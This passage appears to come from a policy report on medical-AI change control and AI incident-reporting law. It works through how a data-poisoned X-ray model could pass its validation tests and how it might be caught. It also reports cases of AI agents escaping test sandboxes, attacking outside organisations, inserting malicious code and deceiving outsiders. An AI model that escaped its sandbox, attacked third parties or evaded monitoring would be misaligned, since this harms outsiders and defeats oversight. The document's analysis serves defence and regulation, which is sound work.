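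The European Union has a similar arrangement for AI. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial change normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the company defined the change at the first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Monitoring, security, user notice and rollback

FDA expects companies to monitor safety and performance as they update a device, and recommends that the protocol explain how. The 2024 version replaced the 2023 draft's phrase "real-world monitoring" with "post-market surveillance plans and procedures". *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) interprets this as a move towards a more formal approach.

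Most of the detail is in an appendix of questions for companies to consider. FDA asks how often they will check for changes in performance, how they will track adverse events for each update, and whether they have criteria for rolling back to an earlier version. It also asks how they will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events. Good answers to that question would fill a large gap in adverse-event reporting.

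Two of the questions deal directly with security. In one, FDA asks how the company will manage and validate cybersecurity when it releases an update, and refers to its premarket security guidance. In the other, FDA asks what would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect the model's performance, which describes poisoning. FDA leaves the choice of controls to the company and notes that not every question will apply to every device.

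Manufacturers should tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has a PCCP. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. FDA also asks whether users can decline an update and how they will see which version produced a result. With a version number beside each result, investigators would know which model to examine after a suspected attack. Devices that must carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version, which could help analysts sort adverse-event reports by version if reporters include the identifier.

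### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the team called this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and could not identify what was holding companies back.

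The team also found that a list of changes was public for about 90% of the 43 plans, a protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. FDA may have seen more, because public summaries can leave out confidential details.

Use of PCCPs is growing in radiology, the largest field for medical AI. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which FDA had cleared in 2025. It also counted 170 devices with plans across all specialties, but that total probably includes many without AI. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, FDA's database conflicted with the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

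None of the public summaries for the 34 described continuous performance monitoring, or how much performance would have to drift before the company retrained the model. Companies may have given FDA this information privately, but a hospital choosing between two products could not tell from the summaries which maker monitors its product more closely.

More companies may adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) now that FDA has refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection programs from 510(k) review. If FDA had granted the exemption, the makers of these programs would have had much less need for a PCCP.

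### Patches, retraining and recovery from an attack

Most security patches don't need a PCCP. Under FDA's 2016 security guidance, the agency typically does not have to review routine patches before release. A patch that closes an unused network port, for example, leaves the model's answers unchanged. PCCPs cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application, so a routine patch is outside the plan and releasing one does not depart from it.

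Retraining changes the model's answers, even when the purpose is to fix a security problem. If the new answers could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company needs either a new application or a PCCP that covers the change. Without such a PCCP, a company could replace a stolen password within days but have to wait for FDA before releasing a model retrained to resist altered scans.

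A PCCP could make recovery from some attacks much faster. If a company discovered that one hospital had supplied poisoned images for its last update, it could roll back to the previous version. It could then remove that hospital's images, retrain the model, run the agreed tests and release the result without a new application. It could also run stored scans through the repaired model to find patients who had received wrong results. FDA asks companies whether they will rerun stored scans after updates and whether they will tell patients about clinically meaningful differences.

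The plan is less useful if the company didn't expect this kind of attack. It may need to add a new type of input or redesign the model in a way the plan doesn't list. If the attacker also corrupted the test images or their diagnoses, the company can't run the agreed test. FDA treats a plan that "cannot be followed" as a deviation, and its ventilator example shows that even a change of reference standard can require a new application.

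Companies could plan for some attacks by listing retraining on deliberately altered images, for example, as a future change in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). They can't list every possible repair, because FDA wants a small number of specific changes. A PCCP will therefore probably work best when an attack does the same kind of damage as ordinary bad data.

### A poisoned update that passes its test

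Companies have begun to use their change control plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated model had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the company checked that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients. These are good checks for ordinary mistakes, but a carefully poisoned model might pass all of them.

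Suppose a company sells a program that looks for tumours on chest X-rays. Under its PCCP, the company retrains the model on images from 20 hospitals, and the model must then get at least 93% of 2,000 other images right. At one hospital, someone has slipped in images that teach the model to give the wrong answer whenever a rare feature is present, such as an unusual type of surgical clip. The feature appears in 1 X-ray in 10,000, and the model works normally on the rest.

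The chance that the test set contains at least one X-ray with the feature is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 18%

So there is an 82% chance that the test doesn't include an X-ray that could reveal the problem. Even if it includes one, a single extra mistake lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, for example from 94.00% to 93.95%. Chance differences in which 2,000 images the company picked would typically change the result by about half a point, ten times as much, so the update passes.

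If hospitals use the program on a million X-rays a year, about 100 will have the feature, and the program will misread all of them. An attacker who can add the feature to chosen X-rays could cause more errors and decide which patients they affect.

A bigger test would not help much. The company would need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one with the feature, and nobody would notice one mistake among 30,000.

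Using test images from other hospitals keeps the attacker from corrupting the correct answers that the company uses to score the model. But if the feature appears only at the poisoned hospital, such as a mark that its X-ray machine prints in the corner, the test images won't include it.

Monitoring after release could catch an ordinary bad update. If the old version was wrong on 6% of X-rays and the new one is wrong on 8%, following up 2,000 patients for each version would probably reveal the difference. The poisoned update, however, raises the error rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. The company would need to follow up roughly 100 million X-rays for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase from overall accuracy.

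### Checks that could catch the poisoned model

The company could compare the new model with the old one on a large archive of X-rays. Nobody would need to know the correct diagnoses in advance, because the company would look only at images on which the two models disagree. In an archive of 100,000 X-rays, about ten would have the surgical clip. If retraining also changed the answer on 2% of the others, there would be about 2,000 ordinary disagreements as well. A person reviewing a random sample of all the disagreements would probably miss the pattern. Grouping them by hospital, machine and visible features would be much more likely to reveal it, since all ten X-rays share the same unusual clip.

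This check fails if the old model was poisoned too, so the company should also include the original version, which FDA already wants in the performance tests.

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model fail. If testers added surgical clips to 200 X-rays, the poisoned model would get all 200 wrong and the fault would be obvious. But testers might not think of surgical clips. If they tried other features, such as implants, text labels and small marks, they would find the fault only if one was close enough to the attacker's choice.

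Data provenance is a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. It would catch an outsider who altered images on their way from the hospital, but not an employee authorised to submit them, because the record would correctly show that the images came from the hospital. The company could still use the record to train 20 extra models, each leaving out one hospital's images, and see whether one behaved differently from the rest. After an attack, the company could also use the record to identify which images to remove.

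In a staged release, a company gives an update to a few customers before the rest. If 5% of customers used the new model for a month, it would read about 4,200 X-rays. The chance that at least one of them had the clip would be about one in three.

| Check | X-rays | Expected number with the feature | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required test | 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Staged release, 5% of customers for a month | About 4,200 | 0.4 | 34% |
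| Old and new models compared on an archive | 100,000 | 10 | Almost 100% |

Staged release is a good precaution against an update that fails often, but it doesn't find rare faults well. If adding a certain feature to X-rays triggers the fault, an attacker can wait to add it until every hospital has the update.

Comparing the models on an archive looks like the best of these checks, because it doesn't require guessing the feature and puts no patient at risk. Combining it with provenance would be better still, because reviewers could then trace a suspicious group of disagreements to the hospital whose images caused it. FDA asks related questions about traceability and malicious data, but doesn't ask for either check in this form in its guidance.

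### FDA's draft guidance on the AI lifecycle

FDA addressed AI security more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft covers AI devices from design to use, whether or not they have a PCCP. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the threats listed in the draft include data poisoning, as well as model inversion and theft, in which an attacker extracts information about a model or copies it.

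The draft also discusses plans for monitoring devices after sale. *From Bench to Bedside* says these plans are meant to detect data drift, a change in the data a model receives, and to respond to safety problems. Drift monitoring would be unlikely to detect the poisoned X-ray model, because the model's input is the same as before and only its answers to 1 X-ray in 10,000 have changed.

FDA does not seem to have finalised its draft guidance on the AI lifecycle by mid-2026. In April the head of its device centre, Michelle Tarver, said the centre planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. FDA had put it on the "B-list", the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. The Congressional Research Service's overview *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) mentions final guidance on PCCPs and on cybersecurity but none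 on the AI lifecycle.

FDA's reviewers may already be acting on the draft. HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices since the draft, including questions on poisoning. This is one firm's impression, but if it is right, companies already have to think about poisoning before they can sell a device.

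### Do PCCPs make oversight continuous?

Jung and Son argue that PCCPs, together with a company's quality-management system, turn security from a single exercise before sale into a process that continues as the software, model and threats change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, expects PCCPs to make regulation more efficient without weakening oversight of patient safety. On this view, a company that has to test every update, compare it with earlier versions and monitor the results will watch its product far more closely than one that sells the same model for five years. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a PCCP does not give a company blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of its model.

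The main objection to these plans is that the company oversees its own updates. It chooses the training data, runs the tests, decides whether a failure counts, and monitors the result. FDA reviews the method once and then may not see the individual updates for years. If the company doesn't suspect poisoned data, nobody else has a reason under the plan to look for it. Plans may also encourage companies to retrain more often, which gives attackers more opportunities.

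The objection is right about detection, but ordinary FDA review might not do much better. If the company with the poisoned X-ray model had filed a new application, FDA's reviewers would have seen the same good result on the same 2,000-image test. They might have asked harder questions about the data, which is a real advantage, but they probably wouldn't have found the surgical clip. Requiring a review of every update would also delay repairs after an attack. For a company that tests carefully, a PCCP is probably better for security overall, but FDA sees too little of what happens for it to count as continuous oversight.

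Congress and FDA both treat the monitoring of AI devices as unresolved. In September 2025, FDA asked the public how best to measure the devices' performance in use. Congress has told FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety once the devices are in use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

FDA could make fuller use of its power under the 2022 law to require notification when a device does not function as intended under its plan. In its current guidance, FDA asks companies to record an update that fails its tests and hold it back, but not to report the failure. An unexplained failure could be the first sign that someone has tampered with the training data, and other companies may be using images from the same hospital. It is unclear whether the law covers an update that never reached a patient, but FDA could at least ask companies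 to report such failures voluntarily.

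## Reporting laws and incident databases for general AI systems

FDA's reporting rules cover AI only when it is part of a medical device. There is no equivalent of MAUDE for chatbots, hiring programs or agents that write software. Until August 2025, no general AI law in the European Union or the United States required companies to report serious failures of such products. The EU, California and New York have since created reporting duties for AI, and another EU law covers security flaws in most kinds of digital products.

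An example from outside device regulation makes these laws easier to compare. Suppose a city's ambulance service ranks emergency calls by urgency with an AI program that runs on a large company's general-purpose model. An attacker gets into the service's network and alters the transcripts of some calls before the program processes them, so the program ranks a heart attack below a sprained ankle. As in the glucose example, the model works normally, but its input is false.

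### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, policing and access to essential services, which include ranking emergency calls. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

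- Death or serious harm to a person's health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for the ambulance service because a human dispatcher makes the final decision. If a caller died after the program ranked the call too low, the provider would have to report the death even if it did not know about the attacker.

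The list of outcomes is broader than FDA's, but it has no category for a malfunction that hurt nobody but could kill someone if it happened again. If an engineer found the altered transcripts before they delayed an ambulance, the provider would not have to report them under Article 73. It would also not have to report a weakness that nobody has exploited. Theft of the model would probably not be reportable either, unless regulators treated it as serious harm to property.

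The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

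The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately. The July 2026 amendments send some reports to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Act doesn't create a public database of these reports.

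Article 73 also protects evidence. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A company that suspected poisoned training data, for example, could not first retrain the model and lose the poisoned version. FDA's Part 803, by contrast, leaves the method of investigation to the manufacturer. But the Article 73 rule binds only the provider, and in the ambulance case the best evidence would be the altered transcripts on the city's computers.

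### An article in force with nothing to apply to

Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act. But the July amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 probably applies to no systems until December 2027.

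Systems already on the market may remain exempt even longer, because the high-risk rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If the city installs its program in 2026 and never changes it significantly, the provider may have no duty to report a death until that deadline.

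The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published only a draft that September, and the final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reviewed the amended schedule. The delay matters because DLA Piper reports that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined. In the notice that opened the consultation, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission asked in particular for examples of how the duty overlaps with other reporting rules.

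Under Article 73, manufacturers of AI medical devices will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If an attack on a scanner injures a patient, the manufacturer will still report it under the EU's medical device rules. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, says the draft guidance takes the same approach to sectors with equivalent duties, such as critical infrastructure under the NIS2 Directive. This saves companies from reporting an injury twice, but no single authority will receive all the reports of attacks on AI.

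### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking it until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

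The article does not set a reporting deadline in days. Its definition was also written for AI systems, meaning finished products, so it is hard to apply to incidents that affect only the model. For example, if a thief copies a model from its developer's servers, no product has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The Code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft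 of a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers.

A signatory to the Code must report stolen model weights even if nobody has been injured. This is the clearest case in any of these rules where an attack on a model is reportable simply because it was an attack. The Code doesn't require signatories to report a weakness that nobody has exploited.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

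California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists what qualifies:

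- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
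- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The theft of a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident until somebody is hurt. By then the developer may be unable to connect the injury to its stolen model, because the thief can run the copy on private computers. The law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but the state can't learn from a published policy that the protection has failed.

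The attack on the ambulance service would probably not count either, even if a caller died, because the attacker changed the transcripts, not the weights. The model was ranking calls as its developer intended, though lawyers could argue that the developer had lost control of it. Poisoned training data is harder to classify, because the attacker changes the weights, but only through the developer's own training run.

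SB 53 has a shorter deadline for emergencies. The developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the triggers that make an incident critical require harm that has already happened, and only deception of the developer can qualify before any harm occurs.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the office or the attorney general may share them with other parts of government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers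 and the attorney general's suspicions. FDA also relies on companies to report, but it can inspect their files.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under the version the legislature first passed, theft of model weights could be reportable without an injury if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then agreed to bring the act closer to California's SB 53, and the two laws now appear to define a critical safety incident the same way. If so, New York will receive reports about twelve days sooner than California, but on the same kinds of attack.

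### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 bases reporting on what an attacker did to a product rather than on whether anyone was hurt. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploited vulnerability, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe incidents affecting a product's security have similar deadlines. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

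The act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including products already on sale. This includes AI software that a customer installs and cameras that recognise faces. The act also covers a model on the manufacturer's server if an installed product can't perform its function without it. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, even if it covers the same company's phone app, which uses the same model. The act also excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules.

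It is unclear how well the definition fits attacks on models. A hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant misbehave exploits a weakness, so the wording seems to cover it. But nearly every language model has this weakness to some degree, and attackers may try new variants every day. A manufacturer could overwhelm the security teams by reporting every successful attack, or it might report only once if it treated them all as a single known vulnerability.

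### The test events under the new laws

| Law | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National authority or AI Office | In practice, December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | No fixed limit; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | August 2025 |
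| SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | New York's financial services department | January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | 24 hours | National security team and ENISA | September 2026 |

The four test events carry over easily to the ambulance service. Theft of the model is a useful fifth event because it has no close parallel among pumps and pacemakers. The answers for Article 73 assume that the high-risk rules have taken effect.

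| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack delays an ambulance and the caller dies | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the attacker exploited a flaw in a product |
| An engineer finds the altered transcripts before anyone is harmed | No | Only if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | No | Yes, on the same condition |
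| A researcher finds a flaw that nobody has exploited | No | No | No | No, but the manufacturer may report it voluntarily |
| A caller dies and everyone blames a busy night | No report in practice | No report in practice | No | No report in practice |
| A thief copies the model and nobody is hurt | Probably not | Yes, under the Code | No | Possibly, as a severe incident |

The Cyber Resilience Act works best for attacks found early. In those cases, FDA's rules depend on a technician deciding to call the manufacturer. But if the attacker got into the city's network with a stolen password, manufacturers may have no product flaw to report.

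None of the reporting laws for general AI systems requires a report about an unexploited vulnerability. FDA's older device rules go further, because Part 806 can require a report once a manufacturer begins a fix. No law helps with attacks that go unrecognised, because every reporting deadline starts when a company learns that something has happened.

### Databases built from news and volunteers

Several organisations without legal powers collect reports of AI incidents. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an event, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. They accept events in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. The database has well over a thousand incidents.

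The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that automatically scans news articles. It separates incidents, in which AI caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Software writes the summaries, which can be unreliable. For example, *Autonomous AI Escapes Sandbox and Launches Cyberattack, Prompting EU Regulatory Response* (2026), an entry from 29 July, is apparently about an OpenAI agent that broke into another company's systems. The summary says the AI escaped its "regulatory sandbox", which is a supervised trial that a company agrees with the authorities. The agent had in fact escaped a technical sandbox, an isolated computer environment. A researcher who trusted the summary would wrongly conclude that a government-approved trial had gone wrong.

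MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Companies submit incidents confidentially, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with approved participants. The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of methods for attacking AI, so its contributors are more likely than a journalist to recognise an attack. Outsiders can't search the shared reports, just as they can't search what device makers tell an ISAO.

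No one seems to have published the share of entries in these databases that involve an attack on an AI system. Counting every entry that involves a malicious person would overstate it, because many describe criminals who used AI to imitate someone's voice or fake a video, and the AI worked as they wanted. An analyst studying adversarial failure would have to count only cases where the AI was the target.

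The contents of the first two databases also depend on news coverage. A journalist has to hear of an event, recognise the part AI played and think the event worth reporting. The attack on the ambulance service might appear if the attacker demanded a ransom, but a few unexplained delays would not.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which AI agents, mostly running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

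AISI's security staff discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began on 25 July, when their monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's actions within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI says the alert came from general security monitoring, and that a system designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner.

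People outside AISI also noticed the malicious code. A volunteer who maintained the software project refused it, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. They could recognise bad code without knowing that it came from an AI agent in a government test, so a report from either would probably have described an ordinary attack by a person.

AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, before going public. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported the disclosure on 6 August, nine days after the alert. This was within the 15 days that SB 53 allows.

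The AI reporting laws probably didn't require any of this. SB 53 applies to companies that train models, not to government testers. It covers Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI found no resulting harm, and the deception was aimed at outsiders rather than at a developer. The lack of harm also makes it hard to call this a serious incident under the AI Act, and the test took place outside the EU. One could argue that the attempts were a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, though the most serious ones failed. The RAISE Act and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules had not yet taken effect. AISI says it published its account of the incident so that others could learn from it.

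In this case the AI system was the attacker, whereas in the ambulance example it is the target. Detection is easier when the AI is the attacker. AISI had records of everything its agents had done and could search all 122 runs for similar behaviour. The agents' actions also reached strangers who had reason to be suspicious. After an attack on the ambulance program, the model developer's records would show normal answers to plausible transcripts. A system can also be both target and attacker, for example when an attacker's hidden instructions turn a company's AI agent against its customers. Investigators would then have to look beyond the agent for the person who caused the failure.

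### The European Commission's inquiries

Two incidents at AI companies were the first test of the EU's new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report that it had noticed models breaking out of their test environment in late May but had not stopped the test. An escape that has harmed nobody resembles a device malfunction found before it hurts a patient. FDA's malfunction rule exists to collect such warnings, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

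Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether companies run models in environments the models can't escape.

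In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The legal dispute is mainly about timing, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.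 The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that reaches the internet is acting in the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so the Commission would have to stretch its meaning to cover an accidental escape.

If the companies win this argument, EU regulators will have much less power over incidents that happen before a model's release. California's law is clearer because it covers models that a developer uses only internally, and the reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

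### Reports received so far

One serious incident report under Article 55 and one decision not to file are publicly known. OpenAI filed the report, which covers the Hugging Face breach. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. Herbosch's view of the breach looks stronger under the Code of Practice, because a model that breaks into another company has plainly been involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the Code can apply to a model that was not yet on the market depends on the same dispute about testing.

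OpenAI did not file a report on a later discovery, the "RubyGems" incident, named after a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article describes the report as required, but also notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The AI Office could settle the question by publishing its view of both cases.

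Both cases involve OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of how often other companies report. They suggest that the AI Office learns of some incidents without a formal report, much as FDA learned of the Hospira and St. Jude flaws after outside researchers had made them public. Both incidents also attracted press attention, and the office might not have learned of an incident that drew less.

California has yet to publish incident figures. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. The state does not have to publish any report OpenAI may have sent it about the Hugging Face breach. If the first summary contains no incidents, it will be hard to interpret, because SB 53 defines reportable incidents so narrowly that a company might not have to report the theft of its model.

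## What AI incident monitoring can take from device surveillance

The new AI laws set deadlines for reporting, but regulators still have to decide what a report should contain, who else may file one and what happens to it afterwards. Device regulators have decades of experience with these choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. It leaves out incidents in which an outsider compromises an AI system, so its advice needs some adapting for attacks.

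### Two intakes and one identifier

A nurse may know that a patient collapsed, while a security researcher may know that a device accepts forged commands. The nurse and the researcher need different reporting forms, but someone has to be able to link their reports.

An analyst could not tell from a report of a flat battery in an Abbott defibrillator whether lithium clusters or an attacker had drained it. If the report had included the model and firmware version, the analyst could at least have checked whether that implant still had the security flaw.

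FDA's unique device identifiers are meant to allow this tracing. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from FDA, recommends similar feedback loops for AI. Current AI reporting forms collect too little detail for such tracing. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that most record only the model's name or leave other details to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through a website or inside another company's product.

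*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposed common format, which has 29 fields. Seven are mandatory, but the system's name and version are not among them. This is understandable, because a member of the public may not know the version. It would be better for the product to attach both automatically when someone presses a "report" button.

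Longpre and colleagues built their own form, FLARE-AI. Reporters say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and their answers determine the remaining questions. Reporters can then send one machine-readable report to several developers, databases and security bodies instead of having to choose between intakes. The form has six required fields, compared with 15 on MITRE's.

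A shared identifier requires somebody to maintain a register, and it should cover the model's instructions, the connected tools and the surrounding software as well as the model itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An identifier for the model alone would not have revealed that change.

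### Reporting without proof of an attack

The FDA could warn hospitals about the Contec monitors while specialists still disagreed about whether they contained a backdoor or a design mistake. AI companies should likewise report when a system may have contributed to harm or did something dangerous they can't explain. Investigators would look for an attacker later.

The OECD format comes close to this. Reporters must state how the AI system was related to the incident, and their choices include "contributing factor", "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse", but an attack on the system or an unknown cause fits only under "other". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown, then send follow-up reports under the same number. A hospital could then report a wrong diagnosis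 on the first day and add evidence of tampering months later.

This would produce more mistaken reports, like the two deaths wrongly linked to Dario's glucose monitor. Publishing suspected and confirmed cases separately would limit the damage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests matching the amount of supporting documentation to the severity of the incident, so a company might need to write only a few lines about a minor unexplained event.

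The trigger for reporting must still be precise, because companies exploit vague ones. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, so companies did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI rule that exempts "expected model errors" could fail similarly, since a company could call almost any wrong answer expected.

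### Near misses

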